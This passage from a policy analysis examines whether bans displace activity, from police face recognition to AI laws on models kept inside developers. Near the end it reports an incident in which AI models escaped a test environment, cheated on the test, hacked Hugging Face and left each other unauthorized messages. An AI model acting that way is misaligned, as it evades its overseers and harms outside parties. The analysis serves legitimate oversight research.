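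The bans clearly caused the requests, since officers who could run their own searches would have had little reason to email a suburb's police. But most of this was probably unlawful evasion of rules that covered outsourced searches and that both cities failed to enforce. San Francisco's police spokesman said the requests had violated the city's ordinance, but the city did not penalize the department. Austin's resolution covers information obtained from face recognition as well as use of the software, so receiving results from Leander would normally break it too, although the city manager can approve exceptions for imminent danger.

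Lawful displacement would be more likely in a city whose ban does not cover searches run by other organizations. The Markup (2021) asked officials in Massachusetts cities with bans how they interpreted them. Police in Easthampton said they could still use face recognition evidence from another law enforcement agency, but not from a business. Northampton's police chief thought both were acceptable, while Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said Northampton's law allowed neither. These answers show that some police believed they had a lawful alternative, but not how often they used it.

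Nobody can calculate a displacement rate from these counts because the number of searches the bans prevented is unknown. Five known requests in about four years would be a small share of the searches if San Francisco's police would otherwise have run hundreds, but a large share if they would have run ten. According to Fortune (2025), most American police departments don't have to report their use of face recognition, and few keep records of it.

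The known requests may also be only part of the total. San Francisco's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, told MacMillan that police commonly sent wanted notices to nearby agencies, which might then run face searches without being asked. The police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". If Boudin is right, the official count leaves out the main route around the ban.

### Live and recorded searches

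Police can run face recognition on live video, to find someone as they walk past a camera, or on recordings, to identify someone later. The EU's AI Act restricts live use more tightly. It bans police from identifying people live in public places by their faces or other biometric features, except for a few purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. Even then, police normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.

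The Act treats searches of recordings as "high-risk", so police may run them under certain conditions. They can ask for approval up to 48 hours after starting to use the system, and don't need it for a first identification of a suspect based on facts tied to the offence. This gives police a reason to wait and search the recording. But the Act counts identification after a short delay as live, so police can't avoid the ban on live identification by pausing the video for a few seconds.

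To show that police had moved from live to recorded searches, an investigator would need counts of both. The counts would have to come from a force that used live identification before the ban took effect in February 2025, because any other force would have had no live searches to displace.

American limits on live face recognition probably prevent future use more than they move existing use. Maine and Montana bar police from using face recognition on live video, according to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025). American police almost always use the technology to identify someone in a photo, as Stanley (2026) explains in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*.

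Police in New Orleans moved from permitted searches to live tracking. City law allowed limited use of face recognition in investigations but banned its use for surveillance. For two years, police secretly worked with Project NOLA, a private group with a network of about 5,000 cameras, some of which can recognise faces. The system can send an alert when someone on a watch list walks past, and it played a role in dozens of arrests. According to The Marshall Project (2025), the city's chief public defender told the *Washington Post* that the usual safeguards disappear when a private body does the work. Supporters say the cameras helped cause a sharp drop in crime.

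The police department said in 2025 that it would suspend the arrangement. The privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber used public records law to obtain emails that show officers still sending photos to Project NOLA in November 2025. When Wollenweber complained, the department replied that sending a photo didn't count as using face recognition. Stanley of the ACLU, which opposes the program, presumes that the practice continued into 2026 but has no records from after November.

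Some police can also follow people without using their faces. Veritone's Track software searches recorded video for a person by body size, hair, clothing and accessories, then assembles a timeline of their movements across cameras. Laws on face recognition often apply to "biometric data", which generally covers faces and fingerprints but not coats or backpacks. Someone who wears the same coat, boots and backpack all winter may be almost as easy to follow by those as by their face.

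Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, told MIT Technology Review that the company began by asking how to help identify criminals if it was "not allowed to track people's faces". His account is unusually direct evidence that restrictions shaped the company's product, Track, but much weaker evidence of how much police have shifted to it. Track had 400 customers in 2025, but they included universities as well as police departments, and it was unclear whether any were in places that ban face recognition. The software also works when a face is hidden or blurred, so police would have wanted it even without the bans.

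### How large would displacement be in AI?

Partial displacement seems a reasonable starting assumption, given rates of about a third for British lending and about half for pollution within companies. At those rates, the displaced activity would have to become two or three times as harmful to cancel the benefit of suppressing the rest. But each study measured only one route, and activity can move by several at once. Gibson's rate, for example, leaves out the waste that moved into water.

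A ready alternative probably makes displacement more likely. The foreign branches were already lending and the sister plants were already running, so both could take on more work without building anything. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing similarly finds that offenders tend to move to places and methods they already know. Casual offenders often give up, while career criminals and people who need the money are more likely to look for other opportunities. After London police closed streets and increased patrols to curb prostitution, many of the women left the trade because they had never been committed to it.

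An AI developer is more like a company with many plants than a casual shoplifter. It has a strong financial motive, and its staff already use each model before customers do, so holding one back takes no new equipment or skill. This suggests more displacement than in most crime projects. But a sister plant can sell the same steel to the same buyers, whereas a model kept inside the company brings in no subscriptions, which suggests less displacement. The rates from banking and pollution can't show which effect is stronger.

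Gibson could also average over plants across the United States, and the Bogotá experiment covered nearly two thousand streets. A 50% rate across thousands of factories would be a poor predictor of what a handful of frontier developers will do.

These studies depended on records of what happened outside the rule. American plants above a certain size must report what they release into air, water and land, and the government has fined companies up to $27,000 a day for reporting problems. Without those reports, Gibson would have seen the cleaner air near the monitors but missed the dirtier water. San Francisco's five requests became public because the city requires its police to report each year on their use of surveillance technology, while the Austin searches became public only through records requests and anonymous sources. To measure displacement in AI, researchers would need developers to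 report internal and public use in the same units, such as computing time or the number of tasks of a given kind.

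## What do AI laws require of a model used only inside the company that built it?

California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to report on the risks of internal use, though only in confidential summaries. Lawyers disagree about how far the EU's AI Act applies to internal use. At the federal level, the United States has a bill and a voluntary testing scheme.

Suppose a company called Tolmer has built a general-purpose model, Plover, that it never meant to release. Plover is large enough to meet every law's size threshold, and Tolmer's engineers in San Francisco, New York and Paris use it every day to write code, much of it for the company's next model.

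### Systems and models in the EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is a model together with the software that lets people use it, such as a chat window or a connection to a company's files. Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope, covers providers that place a system on the market or put it into service in the Union. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market.

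Article 3(11) defines putting into service as supplying a system for first use, either to a deployer or for the provider's "own use in the Union". Tolmer does this when it gives its Paris engineers a coding tool built on Plover, so the tool appears to fall within the Act. (Article 2(1) also covers deployers located in the Union, which would include the Paris office, and foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use in the Union.)

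Whether the Act covers Plover itself is less clear. This matters because most of a frontier developer's duties, including safety tests, security measures and incident reports, apply to the model. The heaviest duties on systems apply only to high-risk uses such as hiring, and a coding tool probably isn't high-risk. According to Botmonster Tech's *EU AI Act rules and deadlines for developers in 2026* (2026), a July 2026 amendment also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, while the duties for general-purpose models already apply.

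Two exemptions could take Plover out of the Act. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. This exemption depends on the model's purpose and can last for the model's whole life. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on a system or model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. That exemption ends at first use, but Tolmer might describe six months of daily coding as a test.

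### The argument that the Act covers internal use

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, concludes that the Act probably covers most models that companies use internally. The main argument has four steps:

1. A developer that wants useful work from a model has to connect it to tools, data and an interface, which turns it into part of a system.
2. When staff in the Union start to use that system, the developer has put it into service for its own use.
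3. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service has also placed the model on the market.
4. Placing a general-purpose model on the market brings it within Article 2(1).

On this reading, the Act applied to Plover from the day Tolmer gave it to the Paris office. The Act would not apply to a model that nobody had yet built into a working system.

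Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be odd, because the Act would then apply to a weak, specialised tool that a company used in-house but not to a far more capable general-purpose model also used in-house. This may be less odd than it looks, since the memo also cites legal scholars who describe the duties on general-purpose models as a light version of those on systems.

The third step is the weakest because it relies on a recital. Recitals help courts interpret a law's articles but can't override them. Pistillo uses this principle to reject a broad research exemption that Recital 109 seems to suggest, but an opponent could use it against the argument from Recital 97. The opponent would argue that Article 2(1) omits putting a model into service and that a recital can't add it. Pistillo could answer that Recital 97 only explains what an existing trigger, placing on the market, means.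 The EU's courts would have to decide which argument is right.

Pistillo also considers a simpler argument that the Act covers internal use. The Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge, and a company's use of a model in its own business could count as commercial activity. But Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of placing something on the market, and it would leave little difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service".

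### Is building the next model scientific research?

Tolmer might respond that Plover is a research tool. The exemption in Article 2(6) requires scientific research to be the sole purpose, so it wouldn't cover a model that also drafts the sales team's emails. Even if only researchers used Plover, the exemption might not apply. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, though the Act defines neither, and product-oriented research becomes subject to the Act once the provider puts the resulting system into service.

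Pistillo borrows definitions from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, which defines scientific research as experiments in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes developing a product or scaling up its production. By analogy, a team that trains a small model with a deliberate flaw, to study how the flaw behaves, would be doing scientific research. A team that uses AI to make its training runs more efficient would be doing product-oriented research, and so would Tolmer's engineers. Kwon and Casper likewise think that speeding up the development of commercial models should not qualify for the exemption.

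The analogy has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider is plainly a scientific project, but it is not laboratory scale. The EU's data protection law describes scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. Purpose can also change, because a learning method discovered in a purely scientific project may become the basis of next year's product.

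Tolmer may find it easier to avoid the Act by limiting where Plover is used than by making any of these arguments. If it blocked Plover in the Paris office, it would no longer be putting a system into service for its own use in the Union. The Act's rule on output used in the Union might still apply if engineers in San Francisco sent Plover's research results to Paris and staff there used them. It is less clear whether the rule would cover code that Plover wrote in California for a product that Europeans later buy.

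Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also concludes that the Act may cover models that companies never release. Andrš wrote in September 2026, after OpenAI reported that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The paper still treated the Act's scope as an open question, which suggests that the July amendment had not settled it.

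### The narrower reading

Huxiu's Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same text. It argues that Article 3(63) leaves a structural gap, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. On this reading, a model that a company is still testing and doesn't intend to release may never become subject to the duties.

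Law firms advising companies take a position between these two. They rely on a later sentence of Recital 97, under which the duties on models should not apply "in any case" if a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights.

The European Commission has restated this as a positive test in its guidelines on general-purpose models. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* lists the guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market. Most are ordinary releases, such as a download or an app. But the list also includes purely in-house use, if the company couldn't supply its customers without it or if it affects the rights of people in the EU.

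According to the law firm Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* (2025), the EU AI Act generally does not apply to a model that a company uses only internally. For example, it does not cover a model that helps employees draft reports and summarise their work. But it does cover a financial company's model that recommends investments, even though only staff can use it, because the company's service to clients depends on the model and its output affects them.

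This test would apply to Tolmer's earlier move of keeping its model Heron inside the company and selling clients only reports. Heron is essential to that service, so the Commission's guidelines would treat Heron as being on the market if the clients were in the EU.

Plover is a closer case, and the answer depends on what "essential" means. Tolmer could point out that its engineers wrote software without AI until a few years ago. The Commission could reply that they no longer do. Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI was generating about 90% of the company's internal code. A company in that position might struggle to ship a product on time without its internal model.

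The narrower reading seems to fit Recital 97 better, because "in any case" suggests that the exception for purely internal processes overrides the rule about building a model into a system. Pistillo quotes that exception only in a footnote. The Commission also enforces these duties, so its guidelines will matter in practice until a court rules. But the exception is much narrower than an exemption for all internal use, and a company that relied on "generally, no" without checking the two conditions could easily be wrong.

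Neither condition depends on how dangerous a model is. Suppose Tolmer trained a model that was exceptionally good at attacking power grids and kept it as an experiment that no product needed. Under the Commission's test, the Act might not cover this model, at least until it harmed someone, even if it covered a mediocre model that gives investment advice.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act covers a few months of internal use before a launch better than permanent internal use, because its requirements are clearer for a model that the developer plans to sell. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out one way to comply, extends this to the entire life of the model, including development before release. Companies that sign the Code agree to go ahead with developing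 or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable.

For a model within the Act's scope, several parts of the Code apply directly to internal use. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Companies have to reassess a model after certain changes, such as giving it new tools or more computing power to run with. They also have to report serious incidents, even if they never release the model.

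The Code lets companies define their own tiers of risk and decide what level is acceptable, so a company could describe its offices as a low-risk setting that needs fewer safeguards. Kwon and Casper also point out that companies must submit the detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results only when they place the model on the market. For a model used only internally, the regulator mainly gets the company's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures.

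The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be the most likely people to tell it about an unreleased model.

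According to *Model access is a supply chain* (2026), a post by the AI vendor Unless, the office's requests covered how companies prevent the theft of their models, what access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor use once a model is public. The office separately sent questions about copyright to more than thirty companies that had published no summary of their training data. The question about theft is also relevant to unreleased models. But none of the reported questions was about which models a company runs in-house, so they don't show how the Commission interprets the Act's scope.

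Incident reports might reveal more, but it is also uncertain which incidents must be reported. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, explicitly address internal use in nearly identical words. Kwon and Casper compared the two laws as they stood in January 2026. Both define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. The main public duty, to publish a transparency report on each new model, applies only when a company deploys the model, so Tolmer would never have to publish one for Plover.

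Large frontier developers have other duties that apply before any release. Tolmer would have to publish a safety framework on its website and review it every year. The framework would have to describe how the company assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people and software overseeing it. Every quarter, Tolmer would also have to send regulators a confidential summary of these assessments.

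If a serious incident occurred, Tolmer would have to report it and state whether it involved internal use. California allows 15 days and New York allows 72 hours, but both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Tolmer would also have to review its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively". Ten engineers at one company might let a model run experiments day and night on 5,000 chips, while 4,000 salespeople at another might each ask a model one question a week. The first company uses far more computing time and the second has far more users, so either could claim that the other's use was the extensive one. Kwon and Casper add that the test might instead depend on how deeply a company has built the model into its work or how much it relies on the results.

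This vagueness may matter less than it first seems, because in the provisions Kwon and Casper quote, "extensively" appears only in the duty to review assessments before a decision. The duties to describe internal risks and send summaries refer to any amount of internal use. Tolmer could therefore dispute when it had to hold the review, but it would find it harder to argue that it owed the regulator nothing.

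The two laws differ in how they help regulators learn about internal models. New York requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew every two years. California has no register, but it protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report concerns, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so. New York's law has no equivalent protection. The law covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, so Tolmer's small office there could determine whether it applied to Plover.

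According to a Huxiu commentary, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act lists development as a trigger for its requirements, so in principle it would cover a model before anyone used it. But the commentary adds that the core disclosure duties still depend on deployment, and that the states supervise earlier stages indirectly, through assessments of internal use and annual third-party audits. The audits presumably come from the Illinois law, since Kwon and Casper found no independent check in the other two states' laws. If so, Illinois would be the only one of the three states to require routine outside checks of what a company reports about its internal models.

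### A federal bill and a voluntary test

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would require anyone developing an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Kwon and Casper think this could include a model that only automates a company's own research. But if Tolmer ignored a request about Plover, the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would not affect the company as long as it used Plover only internally.

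The bill directs evaluators to look for loss of human control and for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. Kwon and Casper note that these risks are especially relevant to internal use, because models inside a company often have fewer safeguards and wider permissions. The bill nevertheless enforces its requirements mainly when a model is released.

With no such law in place, the federal government relies on a voluntary scheme. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies on 2 June to design a framework for testing powerful models. The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to attack or defend computers. Developers can ask for a ruling on a model still under development. They can then give the government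 access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licences or approval before release.

The order does not mention internal use, and its timetable is based on a model's release date. If Tolmer planned to give partners a model on 1 September, the government could have access from 2 August. If Tolmer's staff had started using the model in May, they would have had it for about three months before the government did. Plover has no release date, so although Tolmer could still volunteer it for testing, the order does not indicate when.

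The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final but did not publish it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the open questions. Most of what is known about its scope comes from people who spoke to reporters. They told Ramkumar (2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*) that the framework applies to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and exempts American models whose weights anyone can download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption.

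If the framework follows the order, it would leave out internal use. It would also leave out the release of open models, which is one of the hardest kinds of release to reverse. A company can switch off a hosted model if testers find a problem later, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The exemption for open models might have little effect while American ones remain less capable than the best closed models. It would matter more if a developer released an open model with the same hacking ability as a closed one.

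Companies may also face more pressure to take part than "voluntary" suggests. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety problems emerged later. OpenAI delayed its newest tools while officials finished the framework, and Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. That pressure applies to a company with something to launch, so Tolmer would face little of it over Plover.

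### Three gaps

| Rule | Does it cover a model that stays inside? | Duties during internal use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Disputed; the Commission's test covers models essential to a product or service, or affecting people's rights | Assess and reduce systemic risk; report serious incidents | Detailed model report due only at market entry |
| California SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Public framework; quarterly confidential summaries; incident reports within 15 days | No register or outside check |
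| New York RAISE Act | Yes, for large developers with a link to the state | As in California, plus registration; incident reports within 72 hours | No outside check or whistleblower protection |
| Illinois Act | Yes, since development is a trigger | Risk assessments and probably annual outside audits | Core disclosures wait for deployment |
| Federal bill | Arguably | Hand over code, data and weights on request | Ban applies only outside the developer's custody |
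| Federal testing framework | Not mentioned in the executive order | None | Voluntary; reportedly exempts American open models |

Kwon and Casper group the weaknesses of the EU, California, New York and Senate texts into three gaps. The first is ambiguous scope, as in the dispute over Recital 97 and the missing definition of "extensively".

The second gap is that companies demonstrate compliance at fixed times while their internal models keep changing. A product with outside customers needs stable versions, whereas one approved internal model can split into a dozen variants for different teams. The EU's Code and the state laws try to address this by requiring updates after significant changes, but the company decides which changes are significant. Suppose Tolmer changes Plover 20 times in a quarter, and each change raises its score on a hacking test by one percentage point. Tolmer could plausibly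 call every change minor, although together they raised the score by 20 points.

The third gap is that regulators depend on companies for information about internal models. Under the Senate bill, officials could demand a model's weights only from a developer they already knew about. New York's register would show that Tolmer exists but not that Plover does. The quarterly summaries should mention Plover's risks, but regulators would see Tolmer's conclusions without the test results behind them, so a summary that described a dangerous model as safe would look much like an accurate summary of a safe one.

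### Did lawmakers leave the gaps on purpose?

One reply to Kwon and Casper is that some of these gaps protect research. The AI Act's drafters clearly intended this. Recital 25 states the aim of leaving scientific research and development alone, and Articles 2(6) and 2(8) implement it. Researchers often need to build a flawed or dangerous model to study the flaw, and a duty to document every experiment would burden small teams most. Kwon and Casper accept much of this, and warn that drawing the exemption too narrowly could discourage useful experiments and that forced disclosure could leak trade secrets to competitors.

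This is a good defence of the exemption for work before first use, but a weaker one for the other gaps. Leaving "extensively" undefined doesn't reliably protect researchers, because cautious companies will hold unnecessary reviews and bold ones will skip reviews they need. Trade secrets justify keeping reports confidential, as California and New York do, but not leaving them unchecked. Kwon and Casper point to other industries where inspectors see confidential material without publishing it.

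Even a deliberate exemption can be a coverage gap, though lawmakers may reasonably accept it when the research is worth more than the added risk. That judgement is hardest for models like Plover. When engineers use a model to build its successor, their work is both research and ordinary business, so a law that exempts research but regulates ordinary business needs a way to classify it.

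## Do rules on release lead developers to keep models inside?

Rules on release have probably done little so far to make developers keep models inside. Developers use their best models for weeks or months before anyone else can, but they did so before any AI law existed, and they have several other reasons for it. The main study of delayed releases attributes most of them to regulation. However, it counted models that reached Europe late rather than models kept inside a company.

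### How far ahead are the internal models?

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days, from 24 February to 7 April 2026, before the company announced it. That fits the "at least six weeks" given in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Only selected partners could use the model when it was announced, so the general public lagged Anthropic's staff by more than six weeks.

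The gap can also be measured in capability. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) charts the scores of Anthropic's internal and public models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, compared the two groups day by day from late February to late September and found that the internal models were about 5 points ahead on average. The chart dates each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so the estimate leaves out any earlier use by a smaller team.

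How far a five-point gap puts the public behind depends on how fast scores are rising. If public models gained 15 points a year (an invented rate), the public would be four months behind. At 30 points a year, the same four-month wait would mean a 10-point gap. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap to grow this way as AI research speeds up, and suspects that the wait will get longer too.

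METR saw much more than this chart, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. For OpenAI, the public evidence is mostly indirect. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. These sources are anonymous, but some of the models' results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematics problems.

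### Reasons that have nothing to do with the law

Some of the gap is the time it takes to test a model and fix any problems found. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company's head of safety systems. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior.

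Misuse is a related worry, and Anthropic gave it as the reason for restricting Mythos Preview. According to Mills's sources, many employees no longer believe that anyone can safely release the strongest internal models, and the companies have debated keeping future ones for internal use only. Some think a solution would be to sell scientific or business products built on such a model without giving customers the model itself. That would closely resemble Tolmer's sale of Heron's reports, but the motive would be safety rather than avoiding a rule.

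Releasing a model is also a lot of work. Patel lists filters against misuse, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud companies, public relations, legal review, and extra training in skills that customers want but AI researchers don't, such as designing slides. The model then has to run on chips that the company's own researchers could be using. (Legal review is partly a cost of regulation, so this explanation isn't wholly separate from the law.)

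A company may also gain by keeping a good model from its competitors. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in a September 2026 post that Astra, before its general release, was "probably our biggest competitive advantage". He added that it had let the team bring some plans forward by six months (quoted in Liberty 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). This shows that the delay was valuable to OpenAI, but not that OpenAI delayed the model to gain an advantage.

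Much of that advantage comes from using the model for research. Liberty reports OpenAI figures showing that, by mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. A company that gets this much from a model has less need to sell it, and selling it would let rivals use it for their own research.

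The timing also suggests that these reasons predate the rules. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before releasing it in March 2023, when none of the AI laws in the previous section existed. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (August 2025) described a growing stock of powerful internal models before California and New York had enacted their laws. It attributed the practice to safety testing and to the advantage of having a tool that competitors lack. Release rules therefore can't have started the practice, though they could have affected it later.

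### What 375 releases show

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), provides the most systematic evidence that regulation changes release plans. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

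Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta's rates were the highest, at about 26% and 15%. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

Those 56 cases, in which regulation was the main cause, are 82% of the delays but only about 7.5% of the 750 opportunities for a delay (375 models in each of two regions). The study appears to count a model once for each region that it reached late, because 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, which add up to roughly 68 delays.

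Data protection law was the main barrier, especially its limits on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more obstacles than text-only models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study, and the European Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026.

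The attributions depend on what companies and others said in public. A company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it for a delay that would have happened anyway, so 56 may be too high. It could also be too low if companies kept quiet about legal doubts. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Markeviciute (2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*) that European regulation, mainly the data protection law, had sometimes led companies to delay or withhold models.

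That is good evidence that rules affect where companies release models, but a delay in one region isn't internal use. Suppose Tolmer releases a model in the United States in March and in the EU in May. For two months Americans can use it and Europeans can't, but use inside Tolmer doesn't change. If the rule has moved anything, it has moved use to another country, where the model is public. The EU's longest wait for the top-ranked model, 71 days for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, applied only to the web app. European developers could build on the model from the same day as American ones.

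The study started from a list of releases, so it also couldn't have found a model like Plover, which Tolmer never released anywhere. To look for displacement, researchers would need a list of the models companies trained.

### Did Washington hold up OpenAI's models?

OpenAI reportedly delayed its newest tools while US officials finished their testing framework, and this seems to be true of one model, GPT-5.6. In June 2026, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the model's release over security concerns (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The framework had been ordered by then but was not completed until August. OpenAI first gave the model only to a small group of partners. Chief executive Sam Altman reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to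 slow-track new model release over security concerns*).

So the government held back the public release of GPT-5.6 through a request rather than a binding rule, and the model went into limited release instead of staying entirely inside the company. Limited release was common that year. GovAI found no model released publicly in the first five months of 2026 that was late to reach Europe, but it found several that companies had offered only to approved users.

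The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra in September is weaker evidence that release rules lead developers to keep models inside. The framework was final by then, and OpenAI cited its own researchers' concerns. The week before, OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models, which it would have had no reason to do if it were trying to shift work inside to avoid a release rule. Political pressure may still have contributed, since OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet the president.

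In a third case, GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both Mythos and Fable, a model that had been widely available. Brinton estimates the gap at about 5 points, or 5.4 after accounting for a period when Anthropic had rolled Fable back, which appears to be the same withdrawal. If so, government action added around 0.4 points to the average gap over those seven months. That figure is very rough because the "about 5" is rounded, but it suggests that most of the gap had other causes.

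Regulation can widen the gap without causing displacement. Suppose Tolmer's engineers give Heron 1,000 tasks a day, both before and after its launch. If officials delay the launch by two months, the public falls two months further behind, but the engineers still give Heron 1,000 tasks a day, so no activity has moved. Displacement would occur if the delay increased internal use, for example because Tolmer gave its researchers 10,000 chips it had reserved for customers. That is quite plausible, because idle chips are expensive, but outsiders would need a company's internal usage figures to detect it.

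### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models escaped a test environment meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. They were trying to cheat on the test. The models did not have the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products because OpenAI wanted to measure the most they could do. They obtained some private data from Hugging Face, though OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected.

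According to OpenAI's report, an internal-only research model was the primary driver of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller role. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) had called the main model "pre-release", but a week later it said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. A duty that begins at release would eventually have applied to a pre-release model, but never to this prototype.

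The incident also shows how hard it is for a developer to monitor internal use of its models. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving each other unauthorized messages, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know what those messages meant. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff connected the two events the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's investigation, training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behavior.

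California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but "deliberately omits or removes" them during training and experiments. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the hack.

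The suit relies on California's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. A company can create a nuisance without selling anything, so the state doesn't have to show that OpenAI released the model.

The incident shows that a model can do serious harm before release, even if nobody plans to release it, but it isn't evidence of displacement. OpenAI built the main model for research, so there was no planned release for a rule to prevent, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a rule led the company to keep the model inside.

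But release rules could add to this kind of risk without displacing anything. OpenAI says it runs such tests partly to decide which safeguards a model needs before deployment. A law that made every developer measure its models' hacking ability before release would require more such tests, many of them with safeguards turned down. Without a security standard for the test environment, the law could increase harm inside companies even if they released every model on schedule.

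### Will tighter rules matter more?

Most of the evidence comes from a period when the rules were weak. GovAI's data end in May 2026, before the European Commission could fine anyone under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Just after that, the GPT-5.6 episode showed that a government can slow a major release within weeks of taking an interest in it. Companies may respond differently once a failed test can keep a product off the market.

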